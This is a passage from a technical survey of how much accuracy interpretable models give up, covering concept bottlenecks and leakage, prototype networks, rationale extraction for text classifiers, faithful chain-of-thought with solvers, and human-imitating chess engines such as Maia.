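Here *k* is the number of concepts, *d* is the number of inputs, and *r* is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the labels. With *k* = 10, *d* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.25, the bound is 0.26/1.25, or about 0.21. If the concepts leave something out, however, the bottleneck has an additional error that more data cannot remove.

### Concepts from a language model

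Few large image collections come with concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 list the features of each category. They then used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to score how well each feature fits each picture. Their classifier learns to reproduce those scores from its backbone network's output, and its final layer uses 25 to 35 concepts per category.

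| Dataset | Categories | Training images | Backbone | Black box | Concept model | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 88.8% | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.1% | 65.1% | 5.0 |
| Birds | 200 | 5,900 | ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 2.4 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | over 1 million | ResNet-50 | 48.6% | 43.7% | 4.9 |
| ImageNet (general) | 1,000 | over 1 million | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4.2 |

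The two CIFAR datasets use the same backbone and contain the same number of images, but the loss was twice as large with 100 categories as with 10. Across the other rows, the number of categories doesn't predict the loss well. The backbones used for birds and ImageNet had already been trained on the same kind of images they were classifying, which may have kept those losses down. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives this reason for the small gaps it finds with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on datasets derived from ImageNet.

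Oikarinen and colleagues also gave the ordinary ResNet-50 a final layer with as few connections as the concept model's, and its ImageNet accuracy fell to 74.4%. About 1.8 points of the concept model's 4.2-point loss therefore come from having fewer connections, and the other 2.4 from requiring that layer's inputs to be concepts.

### Leakage

These losses are underestimates if *f* can use information in the concept scores that people can't read. Most concept models give *f* a score such as 0.93 instead of a yes. Suppose the score for "black wings" is usually 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. A person reads "yes" both times, but *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as the information about the label that is in the scores but not in the yes/no answers.

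Leakage can make useless concepts look informative. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that predicts whether a digit is odd or even from the concepts "4" and "5", using images that contain neither digit. The correct answer for both concepts is always no, yet the model's concept scores help predict the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the label. Accuracy was high when the label was predicted from concept scores, but close to chance (50%) when it was predicted from yes/no answers.

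Developers can block much of this leakage by training *f* independently on yes/no concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers accuracy because the two parts can't adapt to each other. *Promises and Pitfalls* adds that yes/no concepts may not remove leakage completely.

Leakage can also come from simple algebra. Many recent models compute the concept scores as *W*_C *z*, where *z* is the list of backbone features, and the category scores as *W*_F *W*_C *z*. Two linear steps in a row amount to one, so a suitable *W*_F can often undo *W*_C and reproduce the ordinary classifier. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how well this works when *W*_C is completely random. For an ordinary linear classifier with weights *w*, the expected squared error of the copy is at most

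$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \;\text{ if } k<d, \qquad 0 \;\text{ if } k\ge d$$

where *k* is the number of concepts, *d* the number of features and λ_max the largest variance of the features in any direction. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, but ResNet-50 supplies only 2,048 features, so the "bottleneck" is more than twice as wide as what enters it.

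In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested linear concept models with vocabulary unrelated to the images. On 100 ImageNet categories, the models scored more than 85% with terms from Roman law, and also with random strings such as "yeoxs". A linear classifier on the same ResNet-50 features, with no concepts, scored 91.3%.

Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step between the features and the concepts, so that the two layers no longer reduce to a single linear layer. With this step, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The step also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts. Training the final layer to imitate the linear classifier raised that accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, still 5.8 points below the linear classifier. On Places365, accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the linear classifier.

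### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proposed another control, the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts that have a nonzero weight for a category:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[(W_F)_{ij}\neq 0\big]$$

With a limit of five concepts, a person can read everything behind a decision, and random concepts are much less able to reproduce the black-box model. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, random concepts averaged 62.0% accuracy over limits from 5 to 30, but only 41.5% at a limit of 5.

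Their own model, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to check whether each concept is visible in the training images. This is how it compares with others on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 black box scores 76.1%:

| Concept model | Concepts per category | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 25–35 | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Label-free | 5 | 60.3% | 15.8 |
| VLG-CBM | 5 | 73.2% | 3.0 |
| De Santis and colleagues | 5 | 71.2% | 4.9 |
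| Random concepts | 5 | 41.5% | 34.6 |

The label-free model's modest loss depended on having about 30 concepts per category. VLG-CBM lost less than a point on birds at the same limit, but De Santis and colleagues found that its training labels reveal the category. The detector looks for a concept only in images of categories for which a language model suggested it. If the language model suggested "orange beak" only for puffins, only puffin images can be labeled as having one, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning "puffin".

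To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza", and VLG-CBM still came close to the black box's accuracy with one or two concepts per decision. But when they had the detector look for every real concept in every image, accuracy on birds was 69.1% with about five concepts per decision, 7.6 points below the black box. Limiting the number of concepts therefore can't make up for labels that contain the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset but had 92% leakage on photographs of faces.

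De Santis and colleagues extract concepts from the black box instead of having a language model propose them in advance. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes the backbone's features using a few active units at a time, and GPT-4.1 then names the units and labels images for them. They also count concepts differently, as the number needed to cover 95% of the contributions to a decision. With an average of five concepts by this count, their model lost 3.0 points on birds (ResNet-18), 4.0 on ImageNet (ResNet-50) and 6.6 on skin lesions (ResNet-50). The skin data has only seven categories, so having few categories does not guarantee a small loss.

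These are among the more credible estimates for five concepts, but they may be too low. Random words still scored far above chance in this set-up, and the real bird concepts did about as well as random words when each decision used ten or more concepts.

### Current backbones

Stronger backbones seem to shrink the gap. Tapli and colleagues combined four backbones with four models for scoring the concepts and tested the combinations on the same 100 ImageNet categories. The table shows the best concept model for each backbone.

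| Backbone | Linear classifier | Concept model | Points lost | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 1.2 | 14% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 0.5 | 7% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 0.4 | 7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | 0.4 | 12% |

The loss in points falls by about two thirds from the weakest backbone to the strongest, but the share of extra errors barely falls. Picking the best of four scoring models also makes the loss look smaller. With the worst, the loss on Perception Encoder was 3.0 points. Tapli and colleagues penalised large weights but did not limit the model to five concepts, so the loss under a strict limit is probably larger. They also say that models trained to imitate a black box need further checks for leakage.

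The loss is also larger when developers don't know the categories in advance. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a version of CLIP that compares images and text only through shared concepts, so that users can type in new categories. It was 3.9 points less accurate than CLIP on average after training on the target dataset, and 9.8 points less accurate without that training. The 3.9-point figure may be too low, because the training labels again come from a detector that looks only for concepts belonging to the image's own category.

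### Side channels and concept embeddings

A list of concepts is rarely complete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of trying to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. In experiments with fewer and fewer bird concepts, missing concepts did the most damage to the models that allow the least leakage.

A side channel can recover the accuracy by sending unnamed features of the image straight to *f* alongside the concepts. A concept embedding can also recover it, by representing each concept as a list of numbers instead of one score. The model still displays a single score for "bone spur", but *f* receives the whole list, which can hold much more information than the score.

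Both methods give up the guarantee that the visible concepts determine the label. Two patients could have identical concept scores and get different grades. Koh and colleagues also point out that with a side channel, nobody can cleanly correct a single concept. A radiologist may mark a bone spur as absent while the unnamed features still carry evidence of one. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes a compromise that combines yes/no concepts with a yes/no side channel, so that the extra information is represented explicitly and separately.

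Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, because a model can use it and still respond properly when people correct its concepts, provided training also minimises the label error with all the concepts set to their true values. This is a good argument for a radiologist who wants to work with the model, but it doesn't help an auditor who must establish what a grade was based on. For the auditor, a side channel recovers accuracy only by relaxing the requirement that people can understand the output.

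### The price of concept labels

Labelling the 112 attributes by hand in all 11,788 bird images would take more than 700 hours, at two seconds for each of the roughly 1.3 million yes/no answers. De Santis and colleagues paid GPT-4.1 about $0.16 per concept to name it and label a sample of images, or about $45 for their 278 bird concepts and $420 for their 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

The cheap labels are not very good. GPT-4.1 judged 25 images at a time and agreed with human labels on 69.5% of a sample of bird images, though the human labels also contain many mistakes. Judging one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. De Santis and colleagues also replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model that produced vaguer concept names and worse labels. Accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.4% on birds, but from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet,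 where the poorer concepts nearly quintupled the accuracy lost by making the classifier use concepts.

Concept labels can also save more money than they cost. The sequential knee model needed a quarter as many X-rays as the black box, but each needed ten concept labels as well as a grade. Its training data is therefore cheaper if adding the ten labels to an X-ray costs less than three times as much as obtaining another graded X-ray. Koh and colleagues note that the labels may be cheap when a doctor has to look at the image anyway, and that obtaining new images may require invasive procedures.

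### Correcting a concept

A person who disagrees with a predicted concept can change it and let *f* recalculate the label. In one case, the skin model of De Santis and colleagues wrongly predicted a carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't there. Setting that concept to zero produced the right diagnosis.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, a much bigger change than any difference between the trained models. The simulation slightly overstates the benefit, since it assumes that the person correcting the model makes no mistakes. It also doesn't compare these corrections with having the same radiologist spend the same time correcting a black box's grade directly, a comparison that a hospital would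 need.

Making a model easy to correct can lower its initial accuracy. The independent knee model had slightly higher error than the others before any corrections, but the lowest error after all ten. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) likewise notes that joint training raises initial accuracy but makes corrections less effective. One joint knee model, trained with very little weight on the concepts, got slightly worse when the true values replaced its predicted concepts, because its predictions no longer matched the concepts' names. On birds, passing probabilities to *f* instead of raw scores made corrections work better but raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

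Concepts can also reduce errors when nobody corrects them. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The black box misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint concept model 48.2%. Several species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and the model relied less on the background. The test was designed so that relying on backgrounds would cause errors, and Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to reduce that reliance.

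### Prototype networks

Birdwatchers often explain an identification by pointing to a part of the bird and comparing it with a known example. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a team that included Rudin, built a network called ProtoPNet that classifies images in a similar way and needs no concept labels. It works in four steps:

1. The backbone turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, each described by a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
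2. The network compares every patch with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species. A prototype is a list of the same length, taken from a patch of a training photograph. If δ is the distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny constant, the similarity is log((δ² + 1)/(δ² + ε)).
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the similarity of the best-matching patch.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

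In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one prototype with a similarity score of 6.5, and the wing matched another with a score of 4.4. A viewer can see both matched pairs of image patches and redo the sum.

Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, so that patches are close to prototypes of their own species and far from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real photograph of that species, so that people can view it as an image. Finally, it refits the weights and pushes those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero.

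Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the matching black box for six backbones, on bird photographs cropped to the bird:

| Backbone | Black box | ProtoPNet | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | −1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | −2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 2.1 |

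Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of only the two weakest black boxes. For a buyer who can choose any backbone, the loss is 2.1 points, because the best black box reached 82.3% and the best ProtoPNet 80.2%. Combining three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but it gives a viewer 30 prototypes per species to consider, and combining three black boxes would probably have raised accuracy too. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while the best published network in the comparison reached 86.5%.

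### Whether people see the similarity

ProtoPNet's explanation works only if patches with similar numerical representations in the network also look alike to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) found that the network can rate patches as similar when they look different, and as different when they look alike. Imperceptible changes to an image made ProtoPNet match prototypes to arbitrary parts of the picture. Ordinary JPEG compression sharply lowered some similarity scores, even though the patches looked much the same to people.

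Studies with people support the same conclusion. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 1,984 pairs of a prototype and its matching patch. They found the two conceptually close in 40% of pairs from ProtoPNet and only 43% from the best method in the study. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), a small study with 15 people, only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes counted as fully useful for identifying the category.

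*HIVE* (2021) compared people's similarity ratings with the scores of ProtoPNet and of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree and not significant for ProtoPNet. People who saw ProtoTree's explanations judged its predictions with 53.6% accuracy, which was not clearly better than guessing.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype methods, still lists the mismatch as unresolved. The loss of about two points on birds is therefore the loss from letting people see which patches the network compared. A network whose matches also looked similar to people might lose more.

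## Text classifiers that must show the words they used

Words, unlike pixels, already mean something to readers, so a text classifier can show its evidence without first turning that evidence into concepts. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and highlights "dull" and "far too long". If it processed the whole review, it could have based the label on other words, and the reader would learn little from the highlighting.

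Select-then-predict models split the classifier into two networks to prevent this. The selector reads the whole text and picks a short extract, called the rationale. The predictor chooses the label from the rationale alone. Both networks can be black boxes, so a person can see which words the predictor received but not how it got from them to the label.

### Learning which words to keep

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two networks together on beer reviews, without telling the selector which words people consider important. Let *z*ₜ be 1 if the selector keeps word *t* and 0 if it drops it. For a review *x* with rating *y*, training minimises the expected value of

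$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

where enc(*z*, *x*) is the rating that the predictor gives after seeing only the kept words. The squared error rewards extracts that are enough to predict the rating. The λ₁ term charges for every word kept, and the λ₂ term charges each time the selection switches on or off, which favours phrases over scattered words. When the task was to predict the rating for a beer's appearance, 96% of the kept words came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance.

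Choosing words makes training hard. Neural networks normally learn by small adjustments, but a selector must either keep a word or drop it. Trying every selection is impossible, because an average review of 145 words has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible selections. Lei and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, sampling a few selections at a time. The selector and the predictor also depend on each other, a problem that *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) compares to the chicken and the egg. The predictor learns little from bad extracts, and a bad predictor gives the selector little useful feedback.

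Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes/no choice with a number that can change smoothly. For each word, the selector draws a random *k* between 0 and 1 from a distribution whose shape it controls, and then stretches and clips it:

$$z=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ -0.1+1.2k)\big)$$

A *k* of 0.05 gives exactly 0, which removes the word, while 0.5 gives 0.5 and 0.95 gives exactly 1. Ordinary training works on such numbers. The expected share of kept words also has an exact formula, so a developer can ask for 10% of the text instead of searching for the right λ₁. But a word can be partly kept, and then the reader sees only the highlight while the predictor can also use the number, which is a form of leakage.

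Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided joint training altogether. Their pipeline, FRESH, works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it only to score how important each word is.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken stretch, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

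The importance scores don't have to explain the original classifier correctly, because the label comes from the new one. FRESH's results also varied less between training runs. On short sentences, over five runs that differed only in their random numbers, one version of the joint method scored between 0.49 and 0.83, while FRESH's best version scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

### One review at 10% and 20%

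Take an invented review of 40 words, whose writer gave the beer's appearance 4.5 stars out of 5, or 0.9:

> Pours a dark brown colour with a thick creamy foam that lasts. Smells of burnt toast and not much else. Tastes thin and sour, with a bitter finish I could not get past. I would not buy this one again.

At 10%, the selector can keep four words, such as "a thick creamy foam". At 20%, it can keep eight: "dark brown" and "a thick creamy foam that lasts". Suppose the predictor guesses 0.80 from the short extract and 0.85 from the long one. With λ₁ at 0.0003 and λ₂ at 0.0006, which are typical of the settings for these reviews, the totals are:

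| Extract | Squared error | Charge for words | Charge for switches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words, 1 phrase | 0.0100 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0124 |
| 8 words, 2 phrases | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0073 |

The long extract scores better here. If the developer more than roughly tripled both penalties, the short extract would score better, and the prediction would be worse.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, measured the effect on real beer reviews, with the task simplified to judging whether the beer's appearance was rated good or bad. A classifier given the full text was right 87.6% of the time. The method of Lei and colleagues reached 83.9% with 20% of the words (3.7 points lower) and 82.1% with 10% (5.5 points lower). Randomly chosen words in the same proportions gave 72.3% and 65.7%, so the selector was picking out most of the useful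 information.

### Accuracy against the full text

Jain and colleagues compared extracts with full texts on five datasets. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms. The last two columns show the best version of each method.

| Task | Average length | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence (SST) | 17 words | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
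| Topic of a news item (AGNews) | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment of a film review (Movies) | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Finding of a medical trial (Evidence Inference) | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Whether an answer about a passage is right (MultiRC) | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH's largest loss is on the sentiment of single sentences, and one of its smallest is on the sentiment of film reviews. A film review repeats its verdict many times, and 30% of it is still more than 200 words. A fifth of a 17-word sentence is only three or four words, which may not be enough to include "not" and the word it applies to. The loss on sentences is smaller when the extracts are longer. Bastings and colleagues sorted the same kind of sentences into five grades of sentiment and got 45.8% right using about 40% of the text, compared with 47.4% using the full text.

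The score fell five points on Evidence Inference, where the classifier has to connect a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. It fell only one point on MultiRC, which is surprising because that task requires combining several sentences. But the full-text score on MultiRC is low for a task with only two possible answers, so the classifier was getting little from the passage and had little to lose when most of it was removed. The table also slightly overstates FRESH's performance, because it uses the best of four versions for each task. The version that uses attention scores (the network's own weighting of words) to select scattered words loses five points on MultiRC and seven on Evidence Inference.

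*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets on which people had marked the evidence, gives another reason to distrust the MultiRC result. One selection model scored 0.648 on MultiRC, against 0.655 for the full-text model, even though the selected extracts had essentially no overlap with the marked evidence. Selection had a clearer effect on tasks where the full-text model did well. With the method of Lei and colleagues, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on film reviews, and from 0.96 to 0.92 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

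ERASER also contains an apparent gain. On complete medical articles of about 4,800 words, the full-text model scored 0.43, and a pipeline that first picked out sentences scored 0.71. However, the full-text model used an older kind of word representation, because DeYoung and colleagues couldn't run the stronger network, BERT, on such long documents. The pipeline ran BERT on one short piece at a time and also learned from the human-marked evidence, which the full-text model didn't use. These differences make the gain weak evidence of how selection affects accuracy.

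These scores date from 2016 to 2020 and come from networks far smaller than current language models. They show how the loss varies with the length of the extract, but a buyer shouldn't use them to forecast what a current system would lose.

### Extracts that carry the label in code

The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label itself and pass it on through its choice of words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case. An ordinary black box classifies the full review, and the selector keeps the first word if the result is "positive" or the first two words if it is "negative". The predictor can then recover the label by counting the words. This model loses no accuracy and meets the formal requirement, but its extracts explain nothing. A less obvious version would keep the three most positive or three most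 negative words, depending on what the black box had already decided.

Nobody has to build such a code on purpose. In one experiment by Yu and colleagues, the method of Lei and colleagues tended to keep colour words such as "yellow", apparently using some colours to signal a good beer and others a bad one. They also tested a selector that predicts the label before it chooses words. To see how much evidence each selector left behind, they trained another classifier on the words it had dropped. These are the results for short reviews of a beer's appearance, with extracts of about eight words:

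| Selector | Accuracy from kept words | Accuracy from dropped words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the label first, with a penalty for leaving evidence behind | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that predicts the label first came within 0.1 points of the full text's 87.1% accuracy, but it kept very little real evidence. The words it dropped were better evidence than the words left over from a random selection, so most of its accuracy must have come from a code that signalled the label through the choice of words. Adding the penalty raised the loss to 1.8 points, which is the more credible estimate of the accuracy lost by requiring a useful extract on these reviews.

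Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether the positions of the kept words encoded a model's label. They trained a network to predict the label from the pattern of kept and dropped positions alone. For the method of Lei and colleagues, the network's accuracy was 69% on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% on news items, where chance is 25%. For FRESH, the figures were 54% and 35%. These results don't prove that the predictors used the positions, since words chosen only for their meaning could also form a pattern, for instance if angry reviewers put their verdict at the end. FRESH's lower figures make sense because nothing in its training rewards the selector for helping the predictor.

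A selector can also mislead readers with an extract that looks reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about Iranian history, whose writer is disappointed only that the film is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, but it highlights "disappointed" and passes that to the predictor, which labels the review negative. If the film were about Hawaii, the label would be positive, even though "Iran" was never highlighted.

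This example shows the limit of "faithful by construction." The predictor uses only the extract, so two texts with the same extract get the same label, but the other words can still influence the label because they help determine what the extract is. An auditor therefore can't show that a classifier ignores nationality by checking that it never highlights a nationality. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily reveal why it selected a given extract or how the predictor used it.

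### Remedies

The penalty in the table comes from a third network, which is trained alongside the selector and predictor to predict the label from the dropped words. The selector loses reward when this network succeeds. Selecting only a code is therefore penalized, because the real evidence is still among the dropped words. However, the selector could include both the evidence and a code, and Zheng and colleagues point out that the fuller extract would even help hide the code.

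Another approach is to stop the predictor from learning the code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trace the problem to training the selector and predictor together. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor learns to make the best prediction from any subset of the input, instead of adapting to the subsets that one selector tends to send. If it receives only the first word of a text, it then treats that word as ordinary evidence, not as a signal from the selector. They also use this idea in EVAL-X, a test that can detect codes in extracts from other methods.

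Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, in which the predictor first labels the full text and the selector then looks for an extract that supports the label. The predictor must give the same label when given only the extract. Like other explanations added after the fact, this leaves accuracy unchanged, but it shows only that the extract would have been enough to produce the label, not that the classifier relied on it. That may be enough for someone who wants to check a decision quickly, but it doesn't meet the requirement that select-then-predict models were built for.

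### What people get from the extracts

Jain and colleagues had people label 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions from extracts alone, with three people judging each one.

| Extract | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, unbroken stretch | 92% | 69% |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 65% |
| Random unbroken stretch | 84% | 65% |
| Random scattered words | 65% | 58% |

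The random extracts serve as a control, and they show that much of the 92% on film reviews comes from seeing 30% of a long review. On MultiRC, the four-point advantage over a random stretch could easily be chance with 100 questions. People did much better with the evidence that other people had marked, so the passages contained helpful short extracts that FRESH didn't find. People also found unbroken stretches easier to read than scattered words.

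*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested extracts of different lengths on people and found that the shortest were mostly not the easiest to understand. Relaxing the length limit may therefore improve clarity as well as accuracy.

Seeing extracts doesn't teach people how the selector works. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in sentences with near-synonyms. When the label stayed the same, the extract still changed in 34% of cases for the model of Bastings and colleagues, and in 23% for a model trained by sampling. Graduate students with a background in machine learning studied ten examples and then tried to match extracts to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would have given about 40. The model of Bastings and colleagues was four points more accurate than the one trained by sampling, even though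 its extracts were less stable.

### Quotations and programs from language models

A current language model can quote its evidence when asked, but because it has read the whole document, its answer may not depend on the passages it quotes. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested such quotations on 250 plans for clinical trials. Two language models made predictions about each trial and quoted up to five passages in support. The test measured whether deleting those passages changed the prediction more than deleting random passages of the same number and length. For predictions of a trial's sample size, deleting the quoted passages had 1.8 to 1.9 times the effect of deleting random ones. For predictions of whether a trial would be completed, the quotations were less faithful than the explanations from a simpler model built on named concepts. A developer who needs a guarantee that the prediction depends only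 on the quoted text could have a second model make it from the quotations alone, but would again have to measure the loss in accuracy.

For problems with exact answers, the extract can be a program. In faithful chain-of-thought, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model translates the question into a program, and a solver (conventional software that follows fixed rules) runs it to get the answer. The solver replaces the predictor. Anyone who can read code can follow how the solver gets from the program to the answer, and because the solver doesn't learn, it can't pick up a private code from the language model. Accuracy should rise on problems with long calculations, because solvers don't make calculation errors, and fall on questions that are hard to express as programs, such as those that depend on common sense.

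The weak point is again the part that reads the question. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before the program. Given a puzzle about who sits in which chair, a model may work out the seating in its reasoning and then write a program that copies those values instead of computing them. The solver's answer still comes from the program, but the program no longer shows how anyone could arrive at it, which makes this another form of the counting trick from the film reviews.

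A program that computes its answer may still solve the wrong problem. If a robot can carry only two boxes at a time and the program omits that limit, the solver may return a plan that satisfies the program but that the robot can't carry out. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) measures this gap as the share of programs that the solver can solve minus the share that also describe the task correctly. When a language model used the solver's error messages to repair its programs, the first share rose but the second remained much lower, because the repairs often fixed the syntax and left the meaning wrong. Counting solved programs therefore underestimates the capability lost.

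*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) filters out some of these programs automatically. For questions with a single correct option, it discards any program that leads to no option or to several, since either result means the translation is wrong. A mistranslation that leads to a single wrong option still passes. Copied answers are easier to catch, because a reader can change a fact in the program, such as who refuses to sit next to whom, and run it again. The program isn't computing the answer if it prints the old seating when the solution should have changed.

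## Game engines restricted to humanlike moves

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can read a chess move, so a chess program doesn't have to turn its output into concepts or quotations. But the best move may depend on a huge number of positions the program examined, and a player who copies it may not know how to continue. Some developers therefore restrict their programs to moves that a person might play. Chess is good for measuring how much capability this restriction sacrifices, because players' strength is rated on a fine scale and more than a billion human games are on record.

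### Engines and imitation policies

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network gives a probability to each legal move and estimates who will win. The search then explores lines of play. At each position *s* along a line, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

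Here *Q* is the average result so far after that move, τ is the network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant *c* sets how much the network's probabilities influence the search. A move with a low probability gets few tries unless the early ones turn out well. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it tried most often. Leela's network learns from games that the program plays against itself, so nothing in its training favours moves that people would find. Stockfish, usually considered the strongest engine, uses a different kind of search and a much lighter network.

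An imitation policy keeps the network but trains it on human games, and it often uses no search. The best-known example is Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) describe in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Maia's nine networks cover rating bands from 1100 to 1900, and each was trained on 12 million games between players in one band on the chess site Lichess. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how often a program's first choice matched the human's move in about 500,000 positions per band, excluding opening moves and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

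Stockfish matched 33–41% of human moves, Leela at most 46% and Maia up to 52.9%. Each Maia network best matched the moves of players near the skill level it was trained on, while each version of Leela matched players of all levels about equally well.

The usual way to make Stockfish beatable is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. This limit did not make its play more humanlike. The strongest versions tested were the best at predicting the moves of human players at almost every level, including players they would easily beat. Weakening an engine this way can therefore remove most of its strength without making its play humanlike.

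### Newer imitation models

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), which studies how that network imitates different levels, it takes both players' ratings as input, grouped into 11 bands. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. Allie also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. Maia-3, from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and takes in the last few positions as well as the current one. These are the results on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

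| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so no program could match human moves 100% of the time. Maia-3 matches 57.1%, and the other 42.9% of its moves may still be humanlike. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move matching for missing this variation. Other recent work focuses on control. *UniMaia* (2026), for example, lets users steer the style of play with prompts in plain language.

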